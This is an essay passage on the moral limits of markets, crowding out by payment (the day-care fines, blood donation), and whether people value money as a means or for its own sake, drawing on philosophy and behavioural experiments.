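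Reputations help buyers when earlier customers could judge what they got, as diners in a restaurant can. They help much less in computer security, where a firm with weak products may keep its customers satisfied for years until somebody breaks in. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who thinks design awards depend mostly on fashion and schmoozing.

A buyer who pays by result only has to recognise success. Wentworth agrees, in a reply to a reader, that people can outsource a goal when success is easy to check. But some results come too late to be useful, and others depend on luck. Of 1,000 financial advisers who each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about 125 will beat it three years running by luck.

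Buyers can also pay for a test, which lets them learn whether a treatment works without understanding it. In 1721, before the Princess of Wales had two of her daughters infected with smallpox to protect them, doctors tried the method on six condemned prisoners, who agreed in return for their freedom. Nobody would allow such a trial now, but all six survived, and one then nursed smallpox patients without falling ill.

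Some tests work even when the buyer can't perceive what she is testing. One of Wentworth's readers describes a colour-blind person with two balls that look identical to her. Her friend says one is red and the other green. She hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If he couldn't see a difference, his chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

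Most skills are harder to test. For those, Wentworth suggests looking for people with something of their own at stake, as Jesty had, or for hobbyists who don't do it for the money. He calls such rules "leaky filters at best" and thinks nothing fully replaces learning the subject. But a beginner who pays for lessons may end up with a teacher who only pretends to know the subject.

Wentworth's argument therefore seems right only about work where success is hard to see or to distinguish from luck. A lawyer can find a good cleaner in a few hours, because anyone can inspect a floor, but finding a good security expert may cost more than the buyer can afford.

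### What law and morality keep off the market

Votes and kidneys have willing sellers, and a buyer could get exactly what she paid for. Sandel still has two objections to selling them. The first is unfairness, because a desperately poor peasant who sells a kidney may have no real choice. The second is corruption, which he defines as valuing something in a lower way than it deserves.

Sandel illustrates both objections with the queues for congressional hearings and the US Supreme Court. Lobbyists who want a seat pay companies about $50 an hour, and the companies hire people, some of them homeless, to wait in line. Before the same-sex marriage cases in 2013, some people queued for five days, which pushed the price of a seat to about $6,000. Everyone involved in the deal gains. The government could address the unfairness to other citizens by taxing the lobbyists and giving those citizens vouchers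 for the same service, but Sandel thinks it would still be wrong to treat access to public debate as a product instead of an expression of equal citizenship. He suggests that a lottery for tickets nobody can resell might be better than queuing or paying.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Sandel cites on higher and lower kinds of valuing, argues that people value things in different ways, as well as by different amounts. We use a hammer, respect a colleague and love a child, and buying and selling suits only the things that are there for us to use. She thinks that applying market norms to pregnancy, as paid surrogacy does, turns women from "subjects of respect and consideration" into "objects of use" (quoted in Rondel 2021, *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*).

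The political philosopher Michael Walzer was concerned with what rich people can do to everyone else. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that different goods should be distributed for different reasons, so that jobs go to qualified people and medical care to sick ones. He thought a society goes wrong when people who have a lot of one good, such as money, can use it to get all the others. He therefore listed "blocked exchanges", things that money should not buy, including political office, criminal justice and exemption from military service. During the American Civil War, a drafted man could pay the government $300 to stay at home. The exemption worked for the men who bought it, but poorer men had to fight.

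Even if selling something degrades it, the law need not forbid the sale. Debra Satz, replying to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, points out that we wouldn't want to ban buying wedding toasts, however tasteless that may be. She adds that a religious person can buy a bible without thinking the price measures its worth. She suggests that fairness may matter more than degradation, as when lobbyists buy political influence. An economist replying in Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due* says that democracy, gender equality and religious tolerance have flourished only in market societies. That is a good reason to want markets in general, but those societies still forbid the sale of votes.

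### May people sell whatever they may give away?

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject most of these limits. Their slogan is that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. Payment isn't what makes contract killing wrong, because killing someone for nothing is also wrong. On the website of GISME, a Georgetown University institute, they allow for exceptions that don't depend on what kind of thing is being sold. A man who has promised to give his guitar away can't sell it without breaking his word, but that is no objection to selling guitars. In *If you can do it for free*, Brennan and Jaworski (2021) make the more careful claim that if people may give something away, there is some realistic way to set up a market in which they may sell it.

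*Markets without Symbolic Limits* answers objections like Anderson's by arguing that the meaning of money is a social convention. On this view, if people feel that paying for a kidney insults the human body, but a market in kidneys would save many lives, they have a reason to change the meaning they attach to payment.

Rondel replies that Brennan and Jaworski confuse single sales with whole systems of buying and selling. Anderson could accept a few paid surrogacies in an emergency and still oppose a surrogacy industry. Rondel also notes that judging markets by their results could count against some markets that people now accept.

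Brennan and Jaworski's claim is about what people are allowed to do. A man is allowed to spend an evening with a lonely neighbour for free, and perhaps he is also allowed to charge her for it, but if he comes only for the fee, he is not her friend.

Votes are a harder case for Brennan and Jaworski. A man may vote for his sister's candidate because she asks him to, but democracies generally forbid him to do it for $50. They could reply that voting for a good candidate does no harm, whoever pays for it. But if votes were for sale, a rich candidate could buy thousands of them and then govern people who hadn't sold theirs, a danger that a favour to a sister doesn't create.

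Hallquist makes a more modest claim, that money makes even unbuyable things easier to get. Money can help friends keep in touch, and an apology is more convincing from a man who has paid for the damage he did. A candidate can buy advertisements, and a patient who can't judge surgeons can pay for three opinions. But wealth can also get in the way of friendship, as it might for the swimmer who won $2 million.

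### A fine for late parents

Payment can also change how people behave. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later, and the other four centres never had one.

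| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

At the centres with the fine, which had about 34 children each, late pick-ups doubled from roughly one in 20 to one in 10, so most parents still came on time. Lateness did not fall in the four weeks after the fine ended.

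Sandel thinks the parents treated the fine as a fee. They had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now they felt they were paying for her time. (In fact, the money went to the owner, and the teacher got nothing extra.)

Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise what the fine taught parents about the consequences of being late. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have excluded their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they would face. Lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing what the centre would tolerate. When the fine ended, they still had no reason to expect anything worse.

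The study can't show which explanation is right, and both could be. Either way, the fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour a babysitter earned, and that probably mattered. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have stopped lateness altogether.

Fines for late pick-ups worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that introduced them at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had a reminder that lateness was wrong and something worse than the fine to fear. Other things may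 also have changed between the two years, and lateness was already rare, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

### Paying for blood

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where all blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many were paid. He argued that paid blood would be less safe, because sellers have a reason to hide their illnesses, and that it would cost more because of waste and administration. He also valued people's freedom to give to strangers, and thought payment would limit it. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that he did not predict that payment would reduce the supply of blood, although people often say he did.

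Niza and colleagues combined five randomised trials of small rewards for giving blood. If 10% of people would give blood without a reward, their estimate implies that about 12% would give with one. The margin of error runs from 9% to 15%, so the rewards might have slightly reduced donations or raised them a good deal. Only two trials measured the quality of the blood. One found no difference, and in the other, offering a free cholesterol test led to slightly more rejected donations.

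A review in *Science* the same year was much more favourable to rewards. According to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*, the economists Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that 18 of 19 rewards increased blood donations (the exception was a free cholesterol test) and that more valuable rewards had larger effects. They found no effect on safety for the 15 rewards with safety data. Unlike Niza and colleagues, they included observational studies, which gave them more evidence, though some of it was less reliable.

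The two reviews are compatible, since Niza and colleagues' margin of error includes a substantial benefit. Individual trials also suggest that larger rewards work better. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (*Rewarding Volunteers*, 2014) offered Americans gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15, and blood donations rose more with the larger cards. Some of the increase came from people changing where or when they gave, and the cards had no long-term effect. In an Argentine trial, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues (*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, 2012) found that only the more valuable rewards increased donations, and that the blood was no less safe.

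Some of the evidence that payment discourages donors comes from asking them what they would do. *Do All Material Incentives for Prosocial Activities Backfire?* (2009) reports a survey of 467 Italian donors, a substantial share of whom said they would stop donating if they got €10 in cash. A voucher for the same amount didn't have this effect. According to IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*, Lacetera and his colleagues think answers to hypothetical questions have misled policymakers. People may say they would refuse cash because refusing sounds generous.

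A reward for one kind of donation can reduce another. Donors to the Belgian Red Cross normally got one thank-you coupon worth €1.50 for giving blood and two for giving plasma, the liquid part of blood. Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025), in *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, tested a third coupon for plasma. Plasma donations rose by 7.1% and blood donations fell by 3.3%. An extra €1.50 hardly pays for the time it takes to give plasma, but a follow-up survey suggested that donors may have wanted to return the kindness or taken the extra coupon as a sign of greater need.

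In North America, paid plasma centres don't seem to have drawn people away from giving blood. *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S* found a small increase in unpaid blood donations after such centres opened.

### When payment crowds out other motives

Crowding out happens when payment weakens a person's other reasons for doing something. Suppose a woman values the satisfaction of giving blood at $24 and the time and discomfort it takes at $20, so she gives. Then the blood service offers her $5. Giving now feels like a badly paid job, and her satisfaction falls to $12. The payment and satisfaction together are worth $17 to her, which is less than $20, so she stays at home. If the service offered $15, the total would be $27 and she would give. If it later stopped paying and her satisfaction didn't recover, she would stop giving.

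A man who values the satisfaction of helping at only $12 wouldn't have given blood without payment, so the blood service can't lose him by offering money. Even if payment halves that satisfaction to $6, a $15 reward is enough to persuade him to donate. This may be why Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, found that lottery tickets increased donations most among less motivated donors.

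Payment is therefore most likely to backfire when it is small and people already had a strong reason to act without it. Deschamps and Pénin describe another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which children collected money for charity. It led Gneezy and Rustichini to advise "pay enough or don't pay at all". Deschamps and Pénin also cite research in which Swiss citizens became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered compensation.

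A small payment can also fail without driving anyone away. *A Model for Rapid Innovation* describes a trial that asked Americans for blood samples for research. About 0.4% of people gave one for $25 or $50, compared with 1.3% for $100. One percentage represents roughly ten people and the other three, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Payment may also affect people who don't receive it. *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with all 41,548 adults in a German city. The payments had no direct effect on vaccination, but people who lived with someone who had been offered one were less likely to get a booster than the control group. Perhaps they resented being left out, or took the payment as a sign that the vaccine was unpleasant.

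*A fair exchange*, which argues for compensating living donors in England, points out that results for blood may not apply to kidneys. Donating a kidney is a much larger sacrifice than donating blood, people normally do it only once, and the payment could be much larger. A payment of $50,000 could easily outweigh any loss of satisfaction in giving. But people as poor as the peasant in Sandel's example would also find it hardest to refuse.

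## How money turns from a means into an end

People buy plane tickets because they want to be somewhere else. In Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate a mistake about means, which is to conclude that passengers must enjoy buying tickets because nobody gets on a plane without one. An ideal planner buys a ticket only when she has a trip to make, and she doesn't need to like tickets for their own sake.

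She would treat money the same way. In the notation of the budget-set argument, her score is u(x), which depends only on what she buys. A person who also wants money for its own sake has a score more like

u(x) + k × s,

where s is the money she never spends and k is how much she likes having each dollar of it. For the ideal planner, k is 0. If k is higher than that, a person will leave something unbought whenever another dollar spent on it would add less than k to u(x), even if she will never find another use for the dollar.

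Many people seem to like money for its own sake. Yudkowsky describes something similar with curiosity. An ideal planner would value information only for its uses, but evolution gave humans a separate drive to find things out. Evolution is unlikely to have given them a separate drive to get money. The psychologists Lea and Webley point out in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) that money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for genes to have adapted to it. People from societies without money also take to it quickly when they move to one that has it. So people must learn to like money, or it must appeal to some older instinct.

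### Aristotle, Mill and Simmel

Aristotle thought people misunderstood what money is for. In Book I, chapter 9 of the *Politics*, he separates two ways of getting wealth. The first supplies a household with the food, tools and other goods it needs to live well, and at some point the household has enough. The second is trade for profit, which grew out of ordinary exchange after people began to use coins. It aims at more coins, and Aristotle says it has no limit.

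Aristotle reasons that every craft pursues its goal without limit but uses its means only as far as the goal requires. A doctor wants her patient to be as healthy as possible, but she gives him only as much medicine as that takes. Likewise, a person needs only so much money if it is a means to living well, but no sum is too large if money is the goal. People confuse these two ways of pursuing money because both involve the same coins. Aristotle adds that many people care more about living than about living well, and because they want life without limit, they also want unlimited means to it. He mentions King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

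Treating money as an end is a mistake, but wanting money without limit doesn't prove that someone has made it. Someone compiling a dictionary could always pay for more entries, so they could want unlimited money only as a means.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a more psychological explanation in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but people use it so often to get things they enjoy that they come to associate it with enjoyment. Eventually, just having money makes them happy and losing it makes them miserable, whatever they might have bought with it. Mill says money has then become part of their happiness. He also noticed that the desire to own money often grows while the desires it could satisfy fade.

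Mill held that happiness is the only thing people want for its own sake. Critics replied that people also want virtue for its own sake. He answered that a means to happiness can become part of happiness, and used the love of money as a familiar example. His evidence was ordinary observation, which can be interpreted in other ways. An old man whose savings grow while he buys less and less may love money, or he may fear the cost of a nursing home.

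In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel held that people have to treat the next step toward a goal as if it were the goal. The neighbour wanted his brother's company, but that required a visa. The visa cost $1,800, so he needed extra shifts, and to get them he had to stay on good terms with his supervisor. He couldn't do any of this well if he thought about his brother all day. Simmel believed that as these chains get longer, the steps can crowd out the goal altogether.

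Money is the most extreme case of a means becoming an end because it is a step towards so many things. Simmel's miser stops at that step and wants the money itself. Lea and Webley quote a passage in which all other goods lie at the edge of the miser's life and a straight road leads from each of them to money at the centre. Simmel also thought that money, unlike anything the miser might buy, can't disappoint him, because it has no hidden qualities to discover, whereas a new coat may turn out to fit badly.

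### Money as tool and money as drug

Lea and Webley sort explanations like these into two groups. According to one, Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things, and only to the extent that they can. On this view, money is like a screwdriver, which nobody would want if there were no screws.

According to Drug Theory, money can also give people some of the satisfaction of a natural reward without its usual benefit. Lea and Webley use "drug" very broadly. For example, saccharin tastes as sweet as sugar but provides no nourishment, and a male grayling butterfly will court a cardboard disc, which doesn't help him reproduce. Many drugs are also addictive and harmful, and people have said the same of money, but Drug Theory doesn't require money to be either.

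The psychologist B. F. Skinner's account, which Lea and Webley count as a drug theory, is close to a modern version of Mill's. Animals learn to work for a token if it regularly comes with food. A token that comes only with food should interest an animal only when it is hungry. If the token also comes with water, warmth and company, the animal will nearly always lack at least one of these. Skinner argued that the token would eventually appeal to the animal even when it lacked none of them.

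Lea and Webley think people use money as a tool most of the time. Their case for Drug Theory rests on a collection of oddities that they think Tool Theory can't explain:

- In a 1947 experiment, children overestimated the size of coins compared with similar objects. Lea later found that British people remembered coins as larger under their old names than under their new decimal ones, although the coins were identical. By then, ten years of rapid inflation had reduced what the decimal coins could buy.
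- Young adults in Britain thought it inappropriate to give their mothers money, yet people find a book token with a price printed on it much more acceptable. If money were only a tool, it would be the best present of all.
- The British press reacted with hostility when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983, and an experiment found that people spent the coins faster than the notes. Americans have resisted dollar coins too.
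- In a brain-imaging study, the prospect of immediate money activated areas associated with immediate reward. The money came as credit at an online bookshop, so the participants would have had to wait days for anything they bought.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The coin experiments tested how people see and remember money, not why they want it. Lea and Webley also admit that people quickly lose interest in a currency when it collapses, as Tool Theory would predict, and that credit cards caught on fast.

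They also cite money illusion, the habit of judging a sum by the number of dollars rather than by what they will buy. Spiller and Ariely (2014), in *The Perceived Value of Money Depends on Irrelevant Uses*, describe research in which people said they would be happier with a large raise during high inflation than with a smaller raise and no inflation, although the smaller raise would have left them better off. But this mistake doesn't necessarily show that people value money as an end, because someone who makes it may want the raise only for what she thinks it will buy.

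Lea and Webley argue partly by elimination. They think the two theories cover every possible biological explanation, so whatever Tool Theory can't explain must belong to Drug Theory. They accept that this wouldn't make Drug Theory a good explanation, and that a sufficiently elaborate Tool Theory could probably explain everything. More speculatively, they suggest that money appeals to an instinct for trading, which grew out of exchanging favours, and to an instinct for playing with objects.

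The division into tools and drugs also leaves out people who have good reasons to treat money as special. Suppose a man drives his sister to hospital and refuses the $20 she offers him because he thinks taking it would turn a favor into a paid service. Tool Theory has trouble explaining why he turns down something useful, and Drug Theory implies that his reaction to money serves no purpose. Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that people value things in different ways, would call his reason rational.

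### Working for points

Experiments can test how people behave when their work earns them a token, such as points or money, that they can trade for something they want. *Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) calls this token a medium. It has no value of its own. Medium maximization means pursuing more of the token at the expense of what it can buy.

AcaWiki's summary of the paper *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which one group of students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the six-minute task, as one would expect if most people prefer both vanilla and less work.

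Another group chose between the same two tasks, but the six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 points for pistachio. Each task still led to the same reward as before, yet more than half of this group chose the longer task and got pistachio.

Three other experiments in the paper found similar effects. In the ice-cream experiment, a few students may have thought pistachio must be better because it required more points. If so, the points still misled them, but as a sign of quality rather than through a simple wish for a higher score.

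Hsee and colleagues think a medium, such as money or points, can create three illusions. One is an illusion of advantage. In the ice cream example, 100 points look better than 60 even when they can only be exchanged for a worse reward.

An illusion of certainty can arise when people are sure to receive tokens but not the reward the tokens buy. Suppose one job pays a $10 meal and another pays a 50% chance of a $15 meal. Most people would take the first job. If the second job pays 100 tokens for certain, and a later coin toss decides whether they buy the $15 meal or nothing, it may feel safer than it is.

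The third is an illusion of linearity, in which tokens rise steadily with effort but the benefit doesn't. It is probably the most important of them for money. Suppose a woman earning $20,000 a year gets three raises of $10,000. On the logarithmic assumption, they add 0.405, 0.288 and 0.223 to her well-being, so the third does little more than half as much good as the first. If she watches only her bank balance, she won't notice this decline. When she applies the rule for deciding whether to work another hour, she will consider her hourly pay, w, but overlook the fall in λ, the value of each extra dollar.

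According to Spiller and Ariely, people will work for more points even when the extra points can't buy anything more. But people still give some weight to the final reward. In one study that Spiller and Ariely review, large differences in price outweighed the attraction of useless points.

Paying attention to the wrong thing can also make people value money too little. An extra dollar should be worth as much as the best thing it would let a person buy. In four studies, Spiller and Ariely found that people's valuations also depended on things they wouldn't buy. In one study, 300 people answered questions about gift cards for Barnes & Noble, a bookshop that also sells music and films. Their opinion of the card depended on how much they liked books, the shop's main product, even if they would have spent it on something else. In some of the other studies, people valued money less than the best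 thing it could buy them.

Some people may be more susceptible to points than others. In three experiments on reward programmes, reported in *Means versus Ends*, Hsieh (2013) found that people who believed that things can change generally paid more attention to the points, while those who believed that things are fixed paid more attention to the reward. Hsieh wrote that it was still unclear how robust medium maximization was.

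### Earning more than one can eat

A decade later, in *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and three colleagues asked whether people overearn, meaning that they give up leisure to work and earn more than they need. This is hard to study in ordinary life because a person who works late may be saving for retirement, for emergencies or for her children's inheritance. The researchers therefore designed an experiment in which none of these reasons applied.

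Each participant wore headphones and sat at a computer. For five minutes she could relax and listen to piano music from a video game, or press a key that interrupted the music with a noise like someone sawing wood. The noise stood for work and earned her chocolates. High earners got one for every 20 noises and low earners one for every 120. In the next five minutes she could eat her chocolates but not earn any more, and she had to leave behind whatever she didn't eat. She knew all this in advance, and her only instruction was to make herself as happy as possible.

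The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013). When the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates would be enough, the most popular answer was four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. High earners had to listen to 80 noises to earn four chocolates, but they listened to an average of at least 214.

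The low earners earned only 2.5 chocolates, fewer than most people would want. Hsee and his colleagues say that both groups did about the same amount of work, and conclude that people work until they feel tired instead of until they have enough. They call this mindless accumulation. The averages suggest that the low earners put up with rather more noise, at least 300 bursts, so people may have responded a little to what they were earning. But the high earners could have stopped much sooner.

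In another experiment, participants earned jokes instead of chocolates, because the researchers wanted them to consume everything they earned and couldn't force anyone to eat. Each participant's jokes all appeared on the screen within three minutes, so earning more jokes left less time to read each one. The best number was about 6.6, or 27 seconds a joke. The researchers asked half of the participants to think first about how many jokes they wanted. These people earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end than those who went straight to work, who earned 11.3 and had 16 seconds a joke.

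A third experiment makes it less likely that some participants enjoyed pressing the key. Participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises, and some saw a message when they reached 12 chocolates saying that they couldn't earn any more. They could keep listening to the noise if they liked it, but they listened to less of it than people without a limit and said they felt happier.

### How far the results reach

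Bownds's blog post *Overearning* (2013), which has the same title as the paper, quotes the researchers' defence of their odd rules. Economists use artificial games to test whether people are ever generous when they have nothing to gain, and Hsee and his colleagues wanted to test whether people ever earn too much when they have no good reason to. The experiments show that they do. But because the rules remove every good reason for earning more, the experiments can't show how much real overtime is mindless. Leftover chocolates were worthless in the experiments, whereas the $1,200 left over from the neighbour's savings later paid for his gearbox repair.

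The stakes were also tiny, and someone who doesn't bother to plan five minutes of music and noise might plan a career more carefully. But a career offers far more distractions, and nobody tells people when to stop earning and start enjoying what they have earned. Hsee thinks the noise was a fair substitute for work, because most people in the world don't much enjoy their jobs. Still, he told Chicago Booth Review, "We're not claiming our result directly applies to real life", and he hoped that other researchers would test the idea outside the laboratory.

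*When enough is not enough* (2020) reports a later laboratory experiment with 153 people that again found overearning, and greedier people overearned more. A survey of 297 people suggested that this was because they cared more about pursuing wealth, not because they found the work less unpleasant. In another study, of 472 people, greedier participants valued money more than time, and people who did so tended to have lower well-being.

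The paper's last study tested 185 people and then retested 133 of them. They still overearned the second time, but by less, so they seem to have learned from experience. More than a quarter had dropped out, and the people who came back may have been the ones most likely to learn.

None of these experiments shows that anyone wanted chocolates or points for their own sake. Most participants seem to have lost sight of their goal for a few minutes, much as Simmel described, and in the joke experiment a single question reminded them of it. A person who loved money in Mill's sense would already know she had more than she would ever use, and the question wouldn't stop her. The finding that greedier people care more about pursuing wealth is closer to what Mill had in mind, but they may have wanted the wealth as a means to something else.

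### In defence of earning without a purpose

Only an ideal planner can work out what every dollar is for. Everyone else has limited time to think, and money is a convenient stand-in for goals that are hard to measure. Michael Norton of Harvard Business School makes this point about the chocolates in a New York Times article, *You Can’t Take It With You, but You Still Want More*. He says people can count chocolates but can't easily measure how good a parent or partner they have been, and that most of the things that make them happy are similarly hard to measure.

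Norton offers this as a reason why people choose earning over happiness, but it also explains why keeping score in money can be sensible. Suppose the neighbour's rule is to put $100 into savings every month. Each payday, he could reconsider the rule by weighing every other use of the $100 against the risk of another breakdown. If that takes him an evening and improves his choice by $5, he is better off keeping the rule and spending the evening with his brother.

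A stand-in for a goal works only while it roughly tracks that goal. An extra $100 nearly always helps someone with an empty bank account, so he can safely aim for more money without thinking further. Aiming for more money works less well as he becomes richer or has less free time, because λ falls and v, the value of his time, rises. He might reconsider whether more money still helps him once a year, or whenever somebody offers him extra work.

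Saving without a purpose can also be rational for someone who doesn't yet know what she will want, such as the nineteen-year-old with no settled plans. Her behaviour could look like mindless accumulation to an observer, but unlike the people with the chocolates, she can keep what she doesn't spend.

### How to tell a means from an end

A sensible saver and a miser can both have large bank balances and no plans for the money, so they can be told apart only by what they do when something changes. The table compares how each would probably respond.

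| What changes | Someone who wants money as a means | Someone who wants money for itself |
|---|---|---|
| A friend asks what the money is for | Names a use or a risk, or starts to wonder whether she needs so much | Gives a reason, but carries on as before if it turns out to be wrong |
| She reaches her goal, or it becomes cheaper | Saves less, or saves for something else | Saves as much as ever |
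| Her future becomes more certain | Spends or gives away some of her reserve | Keeps all of it |
| The emergency she saved for happens | Pays the bill, perhaps with some relief that she can | Puts off paying, or does without |

Other motives can produce the same behaviour as a love of money. A woman who grew up poor may refuse to touch her savings because she is frightened and wants safety more than money. A man who keeps earning after reaching all his goals may want to leave something to his children or to be richer than his brother-in-law. The frozen bank balance from the start of this account would be a cleaner test of whether someone wants money for its own sake, but nobody has to choose whether to work for money they can never use.

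He may also just like his job. One of Bownds's readers knew several very wealthy people who still worked long hours, and wondered whether they were trying to prove themselves or didn't know what else to do. Another reader thought that people keep working because they love the feeling of accomplishing something. But if he would take a duller job for more money he has no use for, the work isn't what attracts him.

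Habit is the hardest motive to rule out. Suppose a woman of 85 has a generous pension for life, free medical care, no heirs and $400,000 in the bank, but keeps a bucket under a leak in her roof because a roofer would charge $2,000. She has almost no future needs to save for, and the repair would plainly do her some good. She may love the money, as Mill's explanation suggests, or she may have been thrifty for 60 years without ever asking whether she still needs to be. If a friend points this out and she calls a roofer the same afternoon, it was habit. If she agrees completely but still doesn't have the roof repaired, Mill's explanation is more likely to be right.

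## What valuing money for its own sake does to other goals

If the woman with the leaking roof really does love her money, she puts up with the leak partly to keep it. Most people would make a less visible sacrifice by working longer than they otherwise would. A small model shows how large that sacrifice can be.

### A model of working hours

Suppose a translator has 60 hours a week left after sleep, meals and errands. She works h of them at $30 an hour after tax, spends everything she earns, and keeps the remaining hours free. She scores a week by

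ln(30h) + ln(60 − h).

One more hour of work adds about 1/h to the first term and takes about 1/(60 − h) from the second. The two are equal when h is 30, so her best week has 30 hours of work, $900 to spend and 30 free hours.

Now suppose she also likes money for itself, and each dollar she earns adds another 0.001 to her score. An hour of work brings in $30, so it now adds 1/h + 0.03. She stops when

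1/h + 0.03 = 1/(60 − h),

which gives about 41.5 hours. She has $1,245 to spend and 18.5 free hours.

This week is worse by her original goals. The extra spending raises the first term by 0.325, but the lost free time lowers the second by 0.484. The net loss of 0.159 is as bad for her as keeping her 30 free hours and cutting her spending by about 15%, from $900 to $767.

An extra value of 0.001 is large in this model. When she spends $900 a week, another dollar is worth 1/900, or about 0.0011, for what it buys, so she values a dollar for itself almost as much as for its uses. The table shows what happens when the extra value is higher or lower.

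| Extra value per dollar | Hours worked | Weekly spending | Free hours | Loss, as a cut in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $900 | 30 | none |
| 0.0001 | 31.3 | $940 | 28.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 41.5 | $1,245 | 18.5 | 15% |
| 0.002 | 47.7 | $1,430 | 12.3 | 35% |

A mild liking for money barely harms her other goals, because the 31st hour of work is nearly as useful to her as the free hour it replaces. The harm grows quickly as she works more and free time becomes scarce.

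A miser, who values only the money she keeps, can harm her other goals far more than the translator, who spends what she earns. If each dollar the translator never spent were worth 0.002 to her, and spent dollars had no extra value, she would work about 43 hours a week, live on $500 and save $800. By her original goals, that is as bad as cutting her spending from $900 to $278.

### When the loss is a mistake

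The translator who works 41.5 hours is getting what she now wants. Her new week is better than the old one if the score includes her liking for money, and worse only if it doesn't.

Any final goal takes time and money from the others. If the dictionary-maker spends 11 hours a week on her dictionary, she has 11 fewer for her friends, and hardly anyone would call that an error. So the 15% loss alone doesn't show that the translator has made an error.

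The extra work was a mistake if she would reject the added value on reflection. For example, a friend might show her the table, and she might say she never meant to care about her earnings that much and cut her hours. But if she says she enjoys building a fortune as other people enjoy climbing mountains, and would choose the same hours again, she is making a trade-off. Her friend may think it a poor way to live, but he can't show that she has miscalculated.

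But her approval settles the matter only for her own losses. If she would have spent some of the missing hours with her children, they lose that time and get nothing from her liking for money.

Many people probably haven't checked whether they value money for its own sake. Mill thought that the love of money grows by association, without anyone choosing it. In the experiment where participants earned too many jokes, they earned fewer when someone asked them to think first.

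### People who put money first

The model assumes that caring about money leaves people with less of something else they value. Psychologists have tested whether people who care a lot about money are worse off. They call this trait materialism, meaning that someone gives money and possessions high priority among their life goals. Their questionnaires rarely ask whether someone wants money for its own sake, so the evidence covers many people besides misers. For example, a man who says that being well off is very important to him may want the money to bring a brother over.

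Kasser and Ryan's *A Dark Side of the American Dream* (1993) reported three American studies of people for whom financial success was a central aim. Participants rated it alongside goals such as close relationships, helping others and accepting oneself, to show who put money first.

Among 118 students, those more centred on money tended to score lower on self-actualisation, which roughly means accepting oneself and living by one's own standards. The correlation was −0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1. At that strength, about 34% of the more money-centred half would score above the middle on self-actualisation, compared with 66% of the other half. Among 117 students, those who put money first were also more depressed (a correlation of −0.24 with well-being). Among 140 people aged about 18, interviewers rated those who put money first as coping less well with life (−0.49).

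Larger bodies of evidence show a weaker link between materialism and well-being. *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being* (Dittmar, Bond and colleagues, 2014) combined 753 results from 259 samples, and its main analysis covered about 147,000 people. The strength of the link depended on how researchers measured materialism.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with well-being |
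|---|---|
| Broad materialistic values and beliefs | −0.19 |
| Importance of money, image and fame compared with other goals | −0.16 |
| Importance of money compared with other goals | −0.16 |
| Importance of money on its own | −0.08 |

At −0.19, about 44% of the more materialistic half would have above-average well-being, compared with 56% of the less materialistic half.

Some of the link may come from the wording of the questions. One question on the most common questionnaire about materialistic values is whether people would be happier if they could afford more things. An unhappy person has more reason to say yes, whatever she values. The strongest link that Dittmar and colleagues found, −0.44, was with compulsive buying, which overlaps heavily with caring about possessions. The link with life satisfaction was −0.13.

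### Wanting money a lot and wanting it most

Suppose Ruth and Paul rate their goals from 1 to 7. Ruth gives wealth a 6 and gives friendship, learning and helping others a 7 each. Paul gives wealth a 5 and the other three goals a 3 each. Ruth values wealth more than Paul does, even though it is her lowest-rated goal and his highest.

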